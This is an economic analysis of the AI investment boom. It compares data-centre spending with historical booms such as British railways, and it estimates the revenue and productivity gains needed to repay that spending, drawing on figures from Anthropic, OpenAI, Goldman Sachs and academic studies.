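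Aldasoro and colleagues reached a less alarming conclusion in the January BIS bulletin. They estimated the rise in AI-related investment at around 1 percent of US GDP, half as large as the rise in IT investment in the 1990s and similar to the shale oil boom of the mid-2010s. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom after 2005 were more than five times as large as the AI rise, relative to GDP.

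That comparison counts IT equipment and software in every industry for the 1990s, but only data centres and factories that make computer hardware for AI. It also became outdated quickly. Goldman's 1.8 percent is a rise since 2022, so by that measure AI investment has almost matched the 2-point rise of the 1990s and will pass it in 2027. By Klein's smaller figure of 1.2 points, the AI rise is still about 60 percent of the 1990s rise, close to what the BIS economists found.

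The BIS and Fox differ on whether total IT investment in mid-2025 exceeded its 2000 peak. The BIS put it at 5 percent of GDP, above the peak, while Fox put it at 4.4 percent for the same quarter, just below the peak. The whole difference is explained by data-centre buildings and hardware factories, which the BIS includes and which were worth about 0.6 percent of GDP by the BIS bulletin's own method.

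The speed of AI investment's growth looks more alarming than its size. Slok expects the hyperscalers' spending to rise from 0.6 percent of GDP in 2023 to 3.1 percent in 2027, an increase of 2.5 percentage points. Telecoms investment rose by 0.4 points in the late 1990s, and American housing investment by 2.2 points between the mid-1990s and 2005. Slok expects AI spending to rise by 0.85 points a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 for housing and about 0.15 for telecoms in their fastest periods. Vanguard, an investment company, also finds that AI investment is rising more steeply as a share of GDP than investment did in most of four earlier cycles, and slightly faster than Vanguard forecast in December 2025.

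Slok shows that AI investment is growing faster than investment did in two recent American booms, but that doesn't make it the fastest on record. Total British investment rose by about 8 percentage points of GDP in the three years to 1847, mostly because of railways. That is roughly 2.7 points a year, three times the pace Slok expects for AI.

Slok's AI figure also divides worldwide spending by American GDP, whereas nearly all the housing was American. Goldman estimates that 58 percent of the world's AI investment is in the United States. If the same share of the hyperscalers' spending were American, Slok's 0.85 points would fall to about 0.5, the same as housing. Goldman's direct forecast for 2027 is a rise of 0.7 points, so AI may still be growing somewhat faster than housing did, but probably not twice as fast.

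Housing investment fell from 6.2 percent of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0 percent at the end of 2008, and Slok mainly worries that AI investment could fall as fast as it rose. A quick fall is possible because a few companies make most of the investment decisions. But it would cost the United States less than an equal fall in housing investment, because foreign suppliers make much of the AI equipment.

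### The $10.3 trillion projection

The strongest claim about the size of AI investment comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings projection for 2025 to 2032. He projects that it will average 3.63 percent of US GDP a year, which he ranks above the canal, railway, electricity, highway and telecoms booms. His estimate of the total starts from the cost of a single site.

A campus that draws 200 megawatts of power costs about $8.2 billion. The building accounts for $2.2 billion, extra power infrastructure for $0.4 billion, and chips and other IT equipment for $5.6 billion. At that rate, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of capacity costs $41 billion. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied this by 200 gigawatts of announced and planned projects to get $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years, that total came to about 2.8 percent of GDP, assuming GDP grows by 5 percent a year in current prices.

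By September he had a more detailed schedule. In its central case, American companies finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 and another 118 later, but never complete a further 227, about 43 percent of the pipeline, according to EconoTimes. The remaining growth is still very large compared with existing American capacity, which he put at about 50 gigawatts in March, with 36 more under construction.

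At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 gigawatts would cost about $7.5 trillion. The remaining $2.8 trillion would go to projects still unfinished at the end of 2032 and cover a little over half their full cost. If the builders cancelled all of these projects, the average would fall to about 2.6 percent of GDP, not far above the railways' long-run average. Lower equipment prices would also reduce the average, to 2.9 percent if the cost per gigawatt fell by one fifth.

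The average also depends on future spending. The share was about 1.2 percent in 2025 and 1.8 percent in 2026, so it would have to average about 4.3 percent from 2027 to 2032. If Goldman's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are right, it would have to average about 5.2 percent from 2029 to 2032, above the top of Goldman's historical range. Stock analysts expect much less. According to Slok, their consensus forecast for the hyperscalers' worldwide spending is roughly 3 percent of US GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029.

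If the projection came true, AI investment over eight years would total about 29 percent of one year's GDP. Even the British railway boom of the 1840s totaled less, at 15 to 20 percent, although it took a larger share of GDP in its peak year.

Van Nieuwerburgh's ranking of American booms is less reliable. His September paper puts railway investment at 2.24 percent of GDP from 1870 to 1890. In October he told Brookings that the historical figures he had compiled were not all measured the same way, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

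Leaving locomotives and wagons out of the railway figure matters a great deal, because the AI total includes chips, which play roughly the same role in a data centre. Chips make up about two thirds of the AI total. Without them, AI investment would average about 1.15 percent of GDP, half the railway figure. The comparison should either include chips, locomotives and wagons or leave them all out. Until someone adds locomotives and wagons to the railway figure, the claim that AI will be the largest American boom is plausible but unproven.

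### Why the life of the assets matters

All these shares measure gross investment, which is everything spent on new assets in a year. Net investment subtracts the value that existing assets lose through wear and ageing. A country that spends heavily on assets that wear out quickly can have high gross investment and hardly any net investment.

When spending has been steady for long enough, a simple rule gives the size of the stock:

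value of assets in service ÷ GDP = yearly investment share × years the assets last.

If a country spends 2 percent of GDP a year on equipment that lasts five years, the equipment in use at any time originally cost about 10 percent of GDP. With the same annual spending on assets that last forty years, the figure is 80 percent.

Economic growth narrows the difference, because old purchases shrink relative to GDP. If GDP grows by 5 percent a year in current prices, the two stocks come to about 9 and 36 percent of GDP, so the railway builder still ends up with four times as much from investing the same share of GDP each year.

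AI data centres fall between these cases because they combine short-lived chips with long-lived buildings. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on data centres, with two thirds going on equipment that lasts six years and one third on buildings and power that last thirty. In the first year, all $100 billion adds to its stock of assets. By the seventh year, $73 billion only offsets depreciation on earlier purchases, leaving $27 billion of net investment. A railway company spending the same amount each year on assets that last forty years would still have $85 billion of net investment.

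For now, AI investment resembles railway investment. The five largest builders spent $912 billion from 2022 through 2025. On the same assumptions, those assets lose about $110 billion of value in 2026, while the companies spend roughly $800 billion on new ones. Most of today's investment therefore adds capacity, and the difference from railways will show only when spending stops growing. Even then, computing capacity could keep rising, because each new chip does more work per dollar than the one it replaces.

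American railway investment fell to 0.3 percent of GDP after 1893, but the network kept working because track from the 1870s was still in place. If AI investment fell that far for six years, most of the chips would reach the end of their useful lives without being replaced. A permanently high share of GDP may therefore be normal for AI, much as businesses never stop buying computers, but AI's customers would have to keep paying for new equipment indefinitely.

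Because chips have short lives, a surplus of them disappears within a few years, whereas a surplus railway can take traffic from its competitors for decades. The quick disappearance of surplus chips helps companies that build later, but the owners still lose the money they spent on them.

The Economist estimates that the average American technology firm's assets last nine years, against fifteen for telecoms assets in the 1990s. Ignoring growth, investment of 2 percent of GDP a year would build up a stock worth 18 percent of GDP if assets last nine years, and 30 percent if they last fifteen. On these figures, AI is more like telecoms than a comparison with fibre-optic cable alone suggests, because a telecoms network also contains switches and other electronics that soon become obsolete.

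### No threshold separates bubbles from lasting technologies

A high investment share is not a reliable sign of a bubble, because no level separates bubbles from sound booms among the earlier booms in the table. A threshold of 1 percent of GDP would include all of them. A threshold of 2 percent would miss telecoms, where many companies went bankrupt, and one of 5 percent would include only the British railways and perhaps the American ones. These thresholds also can't identify technologies that failed, because all the technologies in the table lasted.

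In a 2018 study cited by The Economist, 37 of 51 innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 came with bubbles. On that evidence, important innovations usually come with bubbles, and a bubble is little evidence of whether the technology will survive.

The magazine also scored ten historical bubbles on features such as what started them, how much capital they used, how long the assets lasted and who bore the losses. It judged that a collapse in AI would rank behind only the three great railway busts of the nineteenth century in severity. The ranking is a rough estimate of how much damage a crash would do, not of how likely one is, and the amount of capital was only one of several factors in it.

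The 51 innovations, like Perez's five revolutions, probably include few failed technologies, since somebody still thought each one worth studying. Large-scale failures have happened, but they seldom appear in charts that compare AI with railways. For example, according to The Economist, much of what Japanese electronics firms invested in the 1980s ended up serving no useful purpose.

A technology that disappoints early loses its funding before investment in it reaches 1 percent of GDP, so those that get that far have already persuaded many investors and usually some customers. A large investment share may therefore be a sign that a technology works, which modestly supports the case for AI. It does not show that the last trillion dollars was well spent, since American railways had also proved useful long before the panic of 1873.

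Britain's railways provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same country had several manias over the same technology. Odlyzko finds that investors in the 1830s mania earned above-market returns. They invested about half as much in real terms as investors did in the 1840s, though in a smaller economy. The 1840s mania ended in a long slump for the industry. According to *Railway Mania*, investors had expected a recent improvement in railway profits to continue, but the economy turned down and the companies had built too many lines for the traffic.

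## How much revenue the spending must earn

AI data centres could end up with too little paying traffic, as Britain's railways did. Whether they do depends on the required revenue, which is the yearly sales to AI's end customers that would repay the investment at a stated rate of return. For companies to earn a 10 percent return on the $1 trillion they are investing in 2026, these sales would have to be about $375 billion a year if the assets last eight years, or $528 billion if they last five.

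### From investment to yearly sales

Suppose a company invests an amount K in equipment that lasts n years, and could earn a return of r a year elsewhere. A dollar that arrives in t years is then worth 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t dollars today. If the equipment brings in the same amount of cash, A, at the end of each year, all the payments together are worth

A × (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) ÷ r.

The investment pays if this at least equals K, so the cash needed each year is

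A = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

Banks use the same formula to set mortgage payments. For $1 trillion at 10 percent over five years, the annual payment is $100 billion ÷ 0.379, or $264 billion. Over eight years, it is $187 billion.

This is the cash left after running costs such as electricity and salaries. If these costs take half of sales, the company's annual sales must be twice the required cash, or $528 billion and $375 billion in the two cases. Delay also raises the requirement. If equipment that lasts eight years earns nothing in its first year, it must generate $226 billion of cash in each of the other seven.

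Eight years is a fair average lifespan for a whole data centre, although most chips will not last that long. The usual mix is two thirds chips, which last six years, and one third buildings and power, which last thirty. For that mix, the formula gives $188 billion, almost the same as for eight years.

### Why three well-known estimates differ

The lowest of the well-known estimates comes from JPMorgan. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, citing the bank's November 2025 research, says that a 10 percent return on "current AI investments" could require $650 billion of revenue a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. But Tom's Hardware reports that the figure covers investment through 2030 and that the revenue would have to continue in perpetuity.

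JPMorgan expected that investment to be about $5 trillion. A perpetual 10 percent return on $5 trillion would take $500 billion of the $650 billion a year, leaving $150 billion for electricity, staff and new chips. Replacing the chips every six years would alone cost about $550 billion a year, so $650 billion looks much too low. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the bank raised its investment forecast in June from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Scaling up the $650 billion estimate in proportion gives about $700 billion.

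*How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, estimates that meeting demand for computing in 2030 would take $500 billion of capital spending a year. Bain judges that cloud companies can sustain capital spending of about a quarter of their sales, so $500 billion a year would require $2 trillion of yearly revenue. The formula gives a somewhat lower figure. Owners with eight years' purchases in service at once would need $750 billion of cash a year, which would take $1.5 trillion of sales at a 50 percent margin. But the $500 billion estimate is already out of date, since AI investment in 2026 is twice that.

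The venture capitalist David Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, estimates how much revenue one year's equipment must earn over its life. He starts with the annual rate of data-centre sales expected for Nvidia at the end of 2026, doubles it to include the cost of the rest of the data centre, and doubles it again to allow for a 50 percent margin. The result is $1.5 trillion, or $300 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. He gets the same total by doubling the $750 billion that hyperscalers are spending on data centres.

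Cahn's method doesn't explicitly include a return for the time the owners' money is tied up. If running costs take half of the $1.5 trillion, the owners recover their $750 billion and earn nothing on it. If running costs take only a third, they earn about 10 percent a year over five years.

| Estimate | Investment covered | Revenue required | Formula's answer (10%, eight years, 50% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
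| JPMorgan | About $5 trillion through 2030 | $650 billion a year, in perpetuity | About $1.9 trillion a year |
| Bain | $500 billion every year | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | $1.5 trillion a year |
| Cahn | $750 billion in 2026 | $1.5 trillion in total | $281 billion a year, or $2.25 trillion in total |

### How long AI chips keep earning

Estimates of a chip's useful life usually run from four to six years, according to Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, an analysis from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute. The difference matters because chips take most of the money. For $1 trillion of investment, with a third of it still going on assets that last thirty years, the formula gives:

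| Life of the chips | Cash needed a year | Sales needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $303 billion | $607 billion |
| 4 years | $246 billion | $491 billion |
| 5 years | $211 billion | $422 billion |
| 6 years | $188 billion | $377 billion |

How long the buildings last matters less than how long the chips last. Lee and Greenbaum warn that data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling that the next chips need. If buildings and power equipment lasted ten years instead of thirty, the cash needed would rise by $19 billion a year, compared with $57 billion if chips lasted four years instead of six.

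Some people expect AI chips to have short useful lives because Nvidia now releases a much better design every year. Others expect longer lives, arguing that owners can move old chips to less demanding work, such as answering simple requests or generating training data.

Company accounts show that managers disagree about how long servers will last. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. On $100 billion of servers, going from six years to five raises yearly depreciation from $16.7 billion to $20 billion. Reported profit falls by the difference, but the cash the servers bring in does not change.

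Depreciation also lags behind spending. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that capital spending is higher relative to depreciation than it was at the peak of the dot-com boom. Much of the cost of recent purchases has therefore not yet reduced reported profits, whatever useful life companies assign to the assets.

Rental prices are better evidence, because they show what customers will pay for old chips. Lee and Greenbaum judge that rents for two older Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, are high enough to suggest lives of five to six years or more. But they add that the current shortage of computing could be keeping rents high. Anthropic's costs support that explanation. The company told investors that computing on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than on its multi-year deals, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped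 in the third quarter*.

A chip can also stay in use without repaying its cost, because its owner will keep running it as long as the rent exceeds the running costs. Suppose $667 billion of chips last six years but earn 20 percent less cash each year than the year before. To return 10 percent a year, they would have to earn $235 billion in the first year, falling to $77 billion in the sixth. With steady earnings, $153 billion a year would be enough. How fast rents fall may therefore matter as much as whether chips last four years or six.

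### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Third-quarter 2026 results for the two largest independent AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, became public within days of each other. Anthropic included its results in its filing for a stock market listing. OpenAI gave its figures to investors, and The Information (*OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*) and other outlets obtained them. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares the two companies.

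| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Growth over the quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Growth over the year | From $1.4 billion, about twelvefold | Almost threefold |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. The slowdown was milder in dollars, with revenue rising by about $6.9 billion and then by $5.4 billion. OpenAI's growth sped up from 18 percent, and by the end of September its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Advertising, which OpenAI introduced in February, was bringing in only $1 billion a year in August, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

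Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of its convertible notes. Its operating loss was $567 million, which included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, it made a profit of about $2.5 billion. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion but shrank relative to sales.

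These results allow a rough check on the 50 percent margin. Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion for the quarter. If the suppliers spent 30 percent of that on electricity, staff and upkeep, they had $6.9 billion left to pay for their equipment. Adding Anthropic's adjusted profit gives $9.4 billion, or 56 percent of its sales.

OpenAI's costs were about $20.9 billion. Even if all of that went on computing, the same calculation leaves $14.6 billion for the equipment owners. Subtracting OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss leaves $3.7 billion, or 37 percent of its sales. Together the two companies reach 49 percent at most, so a 50 percent margin is somewhat optimistic for now. PitchBook (2026) estimates Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44 percent, but that figure is not comparable because it is calculated after Anthropic has paid its suppliers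 rent that covers the cost of their chips.

### Counting each dollar once

One customer's payment can appear in the revenue of several companies. For every $100 that customers paid Anthropic in the third quarter, it spent about $58 on computing. Its cloud suppliers, who in turn buy Nvidia's chips, recorded much of that $58 as their own sales. Adding up the sales of Anthropic, its cloud suppliers and Nvidia would therefore count the same dollars more than once. Nvidia's sales are also mostly the investment that customers' payments have to cover. The right comparison for required revenue is the original $100 that customers paid.

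Cloud sales can also grow without enough spending by end customers to support them. OpenAI spent about twice what it earned in the third quarter, so investors in effect paid about half of its bills. When OpenAI uses some of that investor money to rent computing power from a hyperscaler, the rent looks like a return on the hyperscaler's data centres, even though it didn't come from users of AI.

Long contracts postpone the need for revenue. Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft, Google and Amazon at least $269 billion over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). Its commitments to all suppliers total $895 billion, of which $70 billion is due within twelve months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). The $70 billion is slightly more than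 four times its third-quarter revenue. To keep computing at 58 percent of sales, Anthropic would need about $120 billion in sales over those twelve months. Its own customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

A rough estimate of what end customers spend on AI starts with the third-quarter sales of Anthropic and OpenAI, which total $108 billion at a yearly rate. This is slightly too low, because OpenAI counts only its share of some sales made through partners, while Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners. Bernstein and Cummings's figures imply about $180 billion of AI revenue in 2026 for the six builders they studied. Together these come to $288 billion, but that includes the rent Anthropic and OpenAI pay the builders, which is not spending by end customers.

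Subtracting Anthropic's computing bill, about $39 billion a year, leaves roughly $250 billion. If half of OpenAI's costs also went to those builders, subtracting that half too would leave close to $200 billion. The true figure is probably between the two, although counting smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and AI's contribution to advertising sales would raise it. Total cloud sales are a poor substitute because they include rent from AI developers and revenue from ordinary website hosting.

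Much of the equipment bought this year is not yet running, so the fairest comparison is with equipment that companies bought before 2026. Cahn's estimates for earlier years add up to $1.64 trillion of lifetime revenue, which implies $820 billion of spending. For 2026 and 2027, the table uses Goldman Sachs' November forecasts of AI investment.

| Equipment bought | Investment | Cash needed a year | Sales needed a year |
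|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | $820 billion | $154 billion | $307 billion |
| In 2026 | $1.1 trillion | $206 billion | $412 billion |
| In 2027 | $1.8 trillion | $337 billion | $675 billion |
| Total by 2028 | $3.7 trillion | $697 billion | $1.4 trillion |

End customers already pay between two thirds and four fifths of the revenue the older equipment must earn. That share is much higher than comparisons of one year's revenue with the same year's spending suggest. It slightly overstates what the older equipment earns, because some of the chips bought in 2026 already bring in part of the revenue.

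Revenue would then have to rise from $200–250 billion to about $1.4 trillion by the third quarter of 2028, or by roughly 25 percent a quarter for two years. Anthropic and OpenAI together grew almost twice that fast in the latest quarter, but they supply less than half of the total, and the rest is probably growing more slowly. Amazon's cloud sales, for example, grew by 37 percent over a full year. If total revenue grew by 15 percent a quarter, it would reach only about $600–760 billion by then, and the builders would earn well under 10 percent unless later sales made up the difference.

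### Whether lower prices bring in more money

Prices for AI work are falling, so revenue will fall too unless customers use more of it. If the price halves, use must double to keep revenue the same. Economists measure how strongly use responds to price with the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1.5, halving the price multiplies use by 2.8 and revenue by 1.4. With an elasticity of 0.5, use rises by only 41 percent and revenue falls by 29 percent.

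Recent evidence suggests that use is growing quickly enough to offset lower prices. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, yet revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Other changes, mostly greater use, must have added about $6 billion, ten times the amount lost to lower prices. OpenAI also cut prices aggressively while its growth recovered, but it introduced new models and promoted AI agents at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from the price cuts.

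Anthropic's price cuts were worth about 5 percent of its second-quarter revenue. The cost of a given quality of work falls 13-fold each year by Epoch AI's estimate, or by almost half every quarter. Customers have evidently spent most of the savings on better models and harder tasks instead of buying last year's quality for less. Revenue would be more vulnerable if Furman is right that older models become good enough.

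The reason for a price cut also matters to chip owners. Suppose a fully used chip does 4,000 tasks a day at one cent each and earns $40. If better software lets it do 8,000 tasks and the price halves, it still earns $40 if demand doubles. If a price war halves the price, the chip earns $20 however much demand grows, because it can't do any more tasks. A newer chip that does twice the work has much the same effect on an old one, because it lowers the market price without increasing the number of tasks the old chip can do.

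Elastic demand can therefore support heavy spending on new chips while the owners of old ones lose money. Lee and Greenbaum broadly assume elastic demand in their projection of $7.6 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2031. They say cheaper chips could reduce total spending if customers began to need a roughly fixed amount of computing.

### Savings from the builders' own use of AI

Hyperscalers use some of their chips themselves, and the money this saves is part of the return on their investment. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on electricity and upkeep for AI that writes software, and saves $5 billion in salaries. The remaining $4 billion can repay as much equipment spending as $8 billion of sales at a 50 percent margin. The company should count only savings it would not have made without the AI, and should compare them with what the chips could have earned from paying customers. If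 its rivals make the same savings, the company may have to pass some of the gain on to customers to stay competitive.

Customers' savings from AI help the builders only when customers spend them on AI. Bain considers a case in which companies move all their in-house IT budgets to the cloud and reinvest what they save by using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. It puts those savings at about 20 percent of the budgets for those functions. Even in that case, revenue would fall $800 billion short of the $2 trillion that Bain thinks the industry needs in 2030. The reinvested savings are a possible source of AI revenue, so adding them to AI sales would count them twice.

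Goldman Sachs analysts were more hopeful in October 2025. They estimated that AI would bring owners of capital in the United States extra income with a present value of $8 trillion, within a range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, as Fortune (2025) reported. But businesses that use AI would keep part of that income. Stock analysts expect the five largest builders to spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030, according to S&P Global. Some of that spending will be abroad or unrelated to AI, and its present value is lower because most of it lies in the future. Even so, near the bottom of Goldman's range, the builders would have to collect most of the gains to recover their spending.

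## How far productivity must rise

Customers will keep paying $528 billion a year for AI only if it is worth more than that to them. How much more depends on the capture share, the part of a technology's total benefit that its suppliers collect as revenue. If AI suppliers capture a fifth, AI must bring yearly benefits worth about 8 percent of American GDP, or a little over 2 percent of world GDP, for the $1 trillion of investment in 2026 to pay off.

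### From sales to total benefit

The calculation is a single division:

required benefit = required revenue ÷ capture share.

To earn 10 percent on equipment that lasts five years, the builders would need $528 billion a year from customers, about 1.7 percent of US GDP (roughly $32 trillion). If that is one fifth of the benefit from AI, the total benefit would have to be $2.64 trillion a year, of which customers would keep $2.1 trillion. A company that spends $1,000 on AI would, on average, have to save or earn an extra $5,000.

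If all the customers were American, they would have to gain about 8 percent of U.S. GDP from AI, before subtracting what they pay for it. But AI companies sell worldwide, and $2.64 trillion is only 2.3 percent of world GDP. Both percentages are levels that the gain must reach and hold while the equipment is in use, not yearly growth rates.

The sales required grow with each year of construction. Justifying everything the builders buy through 2027 would take about $1.4 trillion in sales a year by 2028, even if those purchases last eight years on average instead of five.

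| Yearly sales needed | Capture share | Total benefit needed | Part that users keep | Users' part as a share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $528 billion (2026 investment) | 50% | $1.1 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 0.5% |
| $528 billion (2026 investment) | 20% | $2.6 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 1.8% |
| $528 billion (2026 investment) | 10% | $5.3 trillion | $4.8 trillion | 4.1% |
| $1.4 trillion (all investment through 2027) | 50% | $2.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 1.2% |
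| $1.4 trillion (all investment through 2027) | 20% | $7.0 trillion | $5.6 trillion | 4.9% |
| $1.4 trillion (all investment through 2027) | 10% | $14.0 trillion | $12.6 trillion | 11.0% |

The last column is the best guide to how far total factor productivity would have to rise, because that measure allows for the cost of the chips and electricity behind the AI. The match is approximate because GDP misses some benefits. For example, it doesn't count what a family gains from planning a holiday with a free chatbot, though the supplier may still earn money from advertising.

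### How much innovators usually keep

The one fifth is an assumption, and history may suggest a much lower share. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators since the Second World War had kept only 2.2 percent of the total gain from their innovations (NBER, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, 2004). They captured about 7 percent in the first year. Imitators, expiring patents and better products then eroded their extra profits by 20 percent a year, while everyone else went on benefiting.

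A discount rate of 9 percent, for example, reproduces his result. At that rate, a benefit to society of $100 a year forever is worth $1,111 today. An income for the innovator that starts at $7 a year and shrinks by a fifth each year is worth $24 today, or 2.2 percent of the benefit to society.

With a capture share of 2.2 percent, AI would have to bring benefits of $24 trillion a year, a fifth of world GDP, to support $528 billion of sales. But Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is narrower than the capture share because it includes only profits above the normal return on investment, whereas required revenue covers running costs and a normal return.

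The earlier law firm example shows how much the two measures can differ. A piece of AI work saves the firm $30 and costs the supplier $8, including chips, so the gain to society is $22. If the supplier keeps 2.2 percent of that gain as extra profit, it charges $8.48, and its revenue is 28 percent of the $30 benefit. The capture share in this case depends almost entirely on the AI's cost relative to the value of the work. If the cost fell to $3, the capture share would fall to about 12 percent, but the supplier would also need much less revenue.

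Nordhaus's estimate is therefore little help in judging whether firms are overinvesting. It matters more to shareholders who bought at prices that assumed extra profits. In an example based on the dot-com boom, he supposed that productivity growth in the "new economy" had jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year. If its companies could keep 90 percent of the gains, their value would rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only the share that innovators had usually kept, it would rise by $400 billion. He suggested that investors might have overestimated how much of the gains the companies could keep.

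AI suppliers may do better than the dot-coms, because building a leading model costs far more than starting a website. But competition from rival and open-weight models could hold their prices down. Nordhaus's average is a poor forecast for any one industry, because it covers industries as different as weather forecasting, where knowledge is public, and pharmaceuticals, where patents are strong. It is still a reason not to assume that AI suppliers will keep a large share of the gains.

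### What the builders must believe

Wachter and Wachter approach the problem from the other end. They take the investment as given and ask how productive AI would have to become for that investment to make sense. Economists call this revealed preference, which means working out what people believe from what they do. The two economists treat AI as a sector of its own, with output

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α,

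where K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity and α, the capital share, is one third.

A firm should keep adding capital until the last dollar brings in just enough to cover the return investors require and the equipment's loss of value. Wachter and Wachter set these at 15 and 25 percent a year, so the last dollar must bring in 40 cents a year. If productivity (z) doubles while capital stays the same, the last dollar brings in 63 cents, so the firm adds more capital. Each addition earns less than the one before, and the last dollar again brings in 40 cents once capital has also doubled. In this model, any jump in productivity multiplies the capital firms want by the same factor, so economists can infer the jump from how much firms are building.

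The sector's starting capital comes from 2022, when the five largest builders spent $155 billion. If that only replaced equipment losing 25 percent of its value a year, they owned $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter then add up actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027, which comes to $2,452 billion. If the boom multiplies desired capital by m, this money must replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand the stock from 620 to 620 × m, and replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

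2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75 × m).

AI-sector productivity must rise by a factor of m = 2.69, which the two economists report as 2.7-fold. The corresponding rise in total factor productivity would be smaller, because with the same capital and labour the sector's output would rise 1.93-fold. The rest of the increase would come from added capital.

If AI equipment lost 15 percent of its value a year instead of 25, the implied rise in productivity would be only 2.2-fold. The required return matters only if it changes. If it fell from 15 to 10 percent because investors had become keener on AI, firms would want 22 percent more capital with no change in productivity, and the implied rise would again be about 2.2-fold. On the other hand, some of the $155 billion went on things like warehouses, so the true starting stock of AI equipment was probably smaller and the implied rise larger.

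Wachter and Wachter then estimate how the boom would affect American GDP by 2030. Under their assumptions, the AI sector produced 3.1 percent of GDP, or about $740 billion, before the boom. The boom alone adds 5.4 percent to GDP. They also assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and the same chance of another in 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 |
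|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5.4% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 19.7% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58.2% |

Only the 5.4 percent follows from the investment figures. The 20 and 58 percent cases are scenarios because they rely on 50 percent chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, with some support from industry forecasts. Even the lowest case depends on a large starting sector. Generative AI had almost no sales in 2022, so most of the $740 billion must come from older businesses such as online shopping and search.

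The model in effect sets the capture share at 100 percent, because it counts only the AI sector's own output and assumes no productivity gains in the rest of the economy. The extra output in the lowest case is about $1.3 trillion a year, close to the $1.4 trillion of sales the required revenue formula gives for 2028. The figures are close partly by chance, since Wachter and Wachter assume a higher return and faster wear on a smaller investment. If suppliers captured only a fifth of the benefit, $1.3 trillion would imply a total benefit of $6.5 trillion, or nearly 6 percent of world GDP.

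The calculation shows what firms must believe if they expect to earn their required return. It doesn't show that the boom will happen, and firms can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the risk to the overbuilding of fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and warn that failure would make this "the largest misallocation of capital in history". They also accept that a race could push spending above what all the firms together can justify. When they repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor, the implied rise still ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. The spending is therefore hard to explain unless firms believe in large gains, though each may believe that it will be the one to win.

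### Why forecasts differ more than tenfold

Most forecasters start from the tasks that people do at work. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a result known as Hulten's theorem:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

In Fortune (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks over ten years and save about 14 percent on them. That would raise productivity by 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 points a year. His estimate has barely changed since. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports it as 0.55 percent over ten years, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated. GDP would rise somewhat more, by 1 to 1.5 percent.

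Other estimates are much higher. In a July BIS bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues found a median gain of about 0.5 percentage points a year across published studies. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that AI could raise productivity growth by about 1 point a year. For comparison, it also cites estimates of 0.9 points a year for electricity in Europe, once it was widely used, and 0.5 points for information technology.

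The World Bank attributes much of the disagreement to a few inputs. Studies of the United States put the share of tasks that will become more productive anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. Some find that AI raises productivity in a task by 50 percent or more, which cuts its cost by a third. Hulten's theorem then gives:

| Share of tasks | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
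| 4.6% | 14% | 0.6% | 0.06 points |
| 4.6% | 33% | 1.5% | 0.15 points |
| 15% | 14% | 2.1% | 0.2 points |
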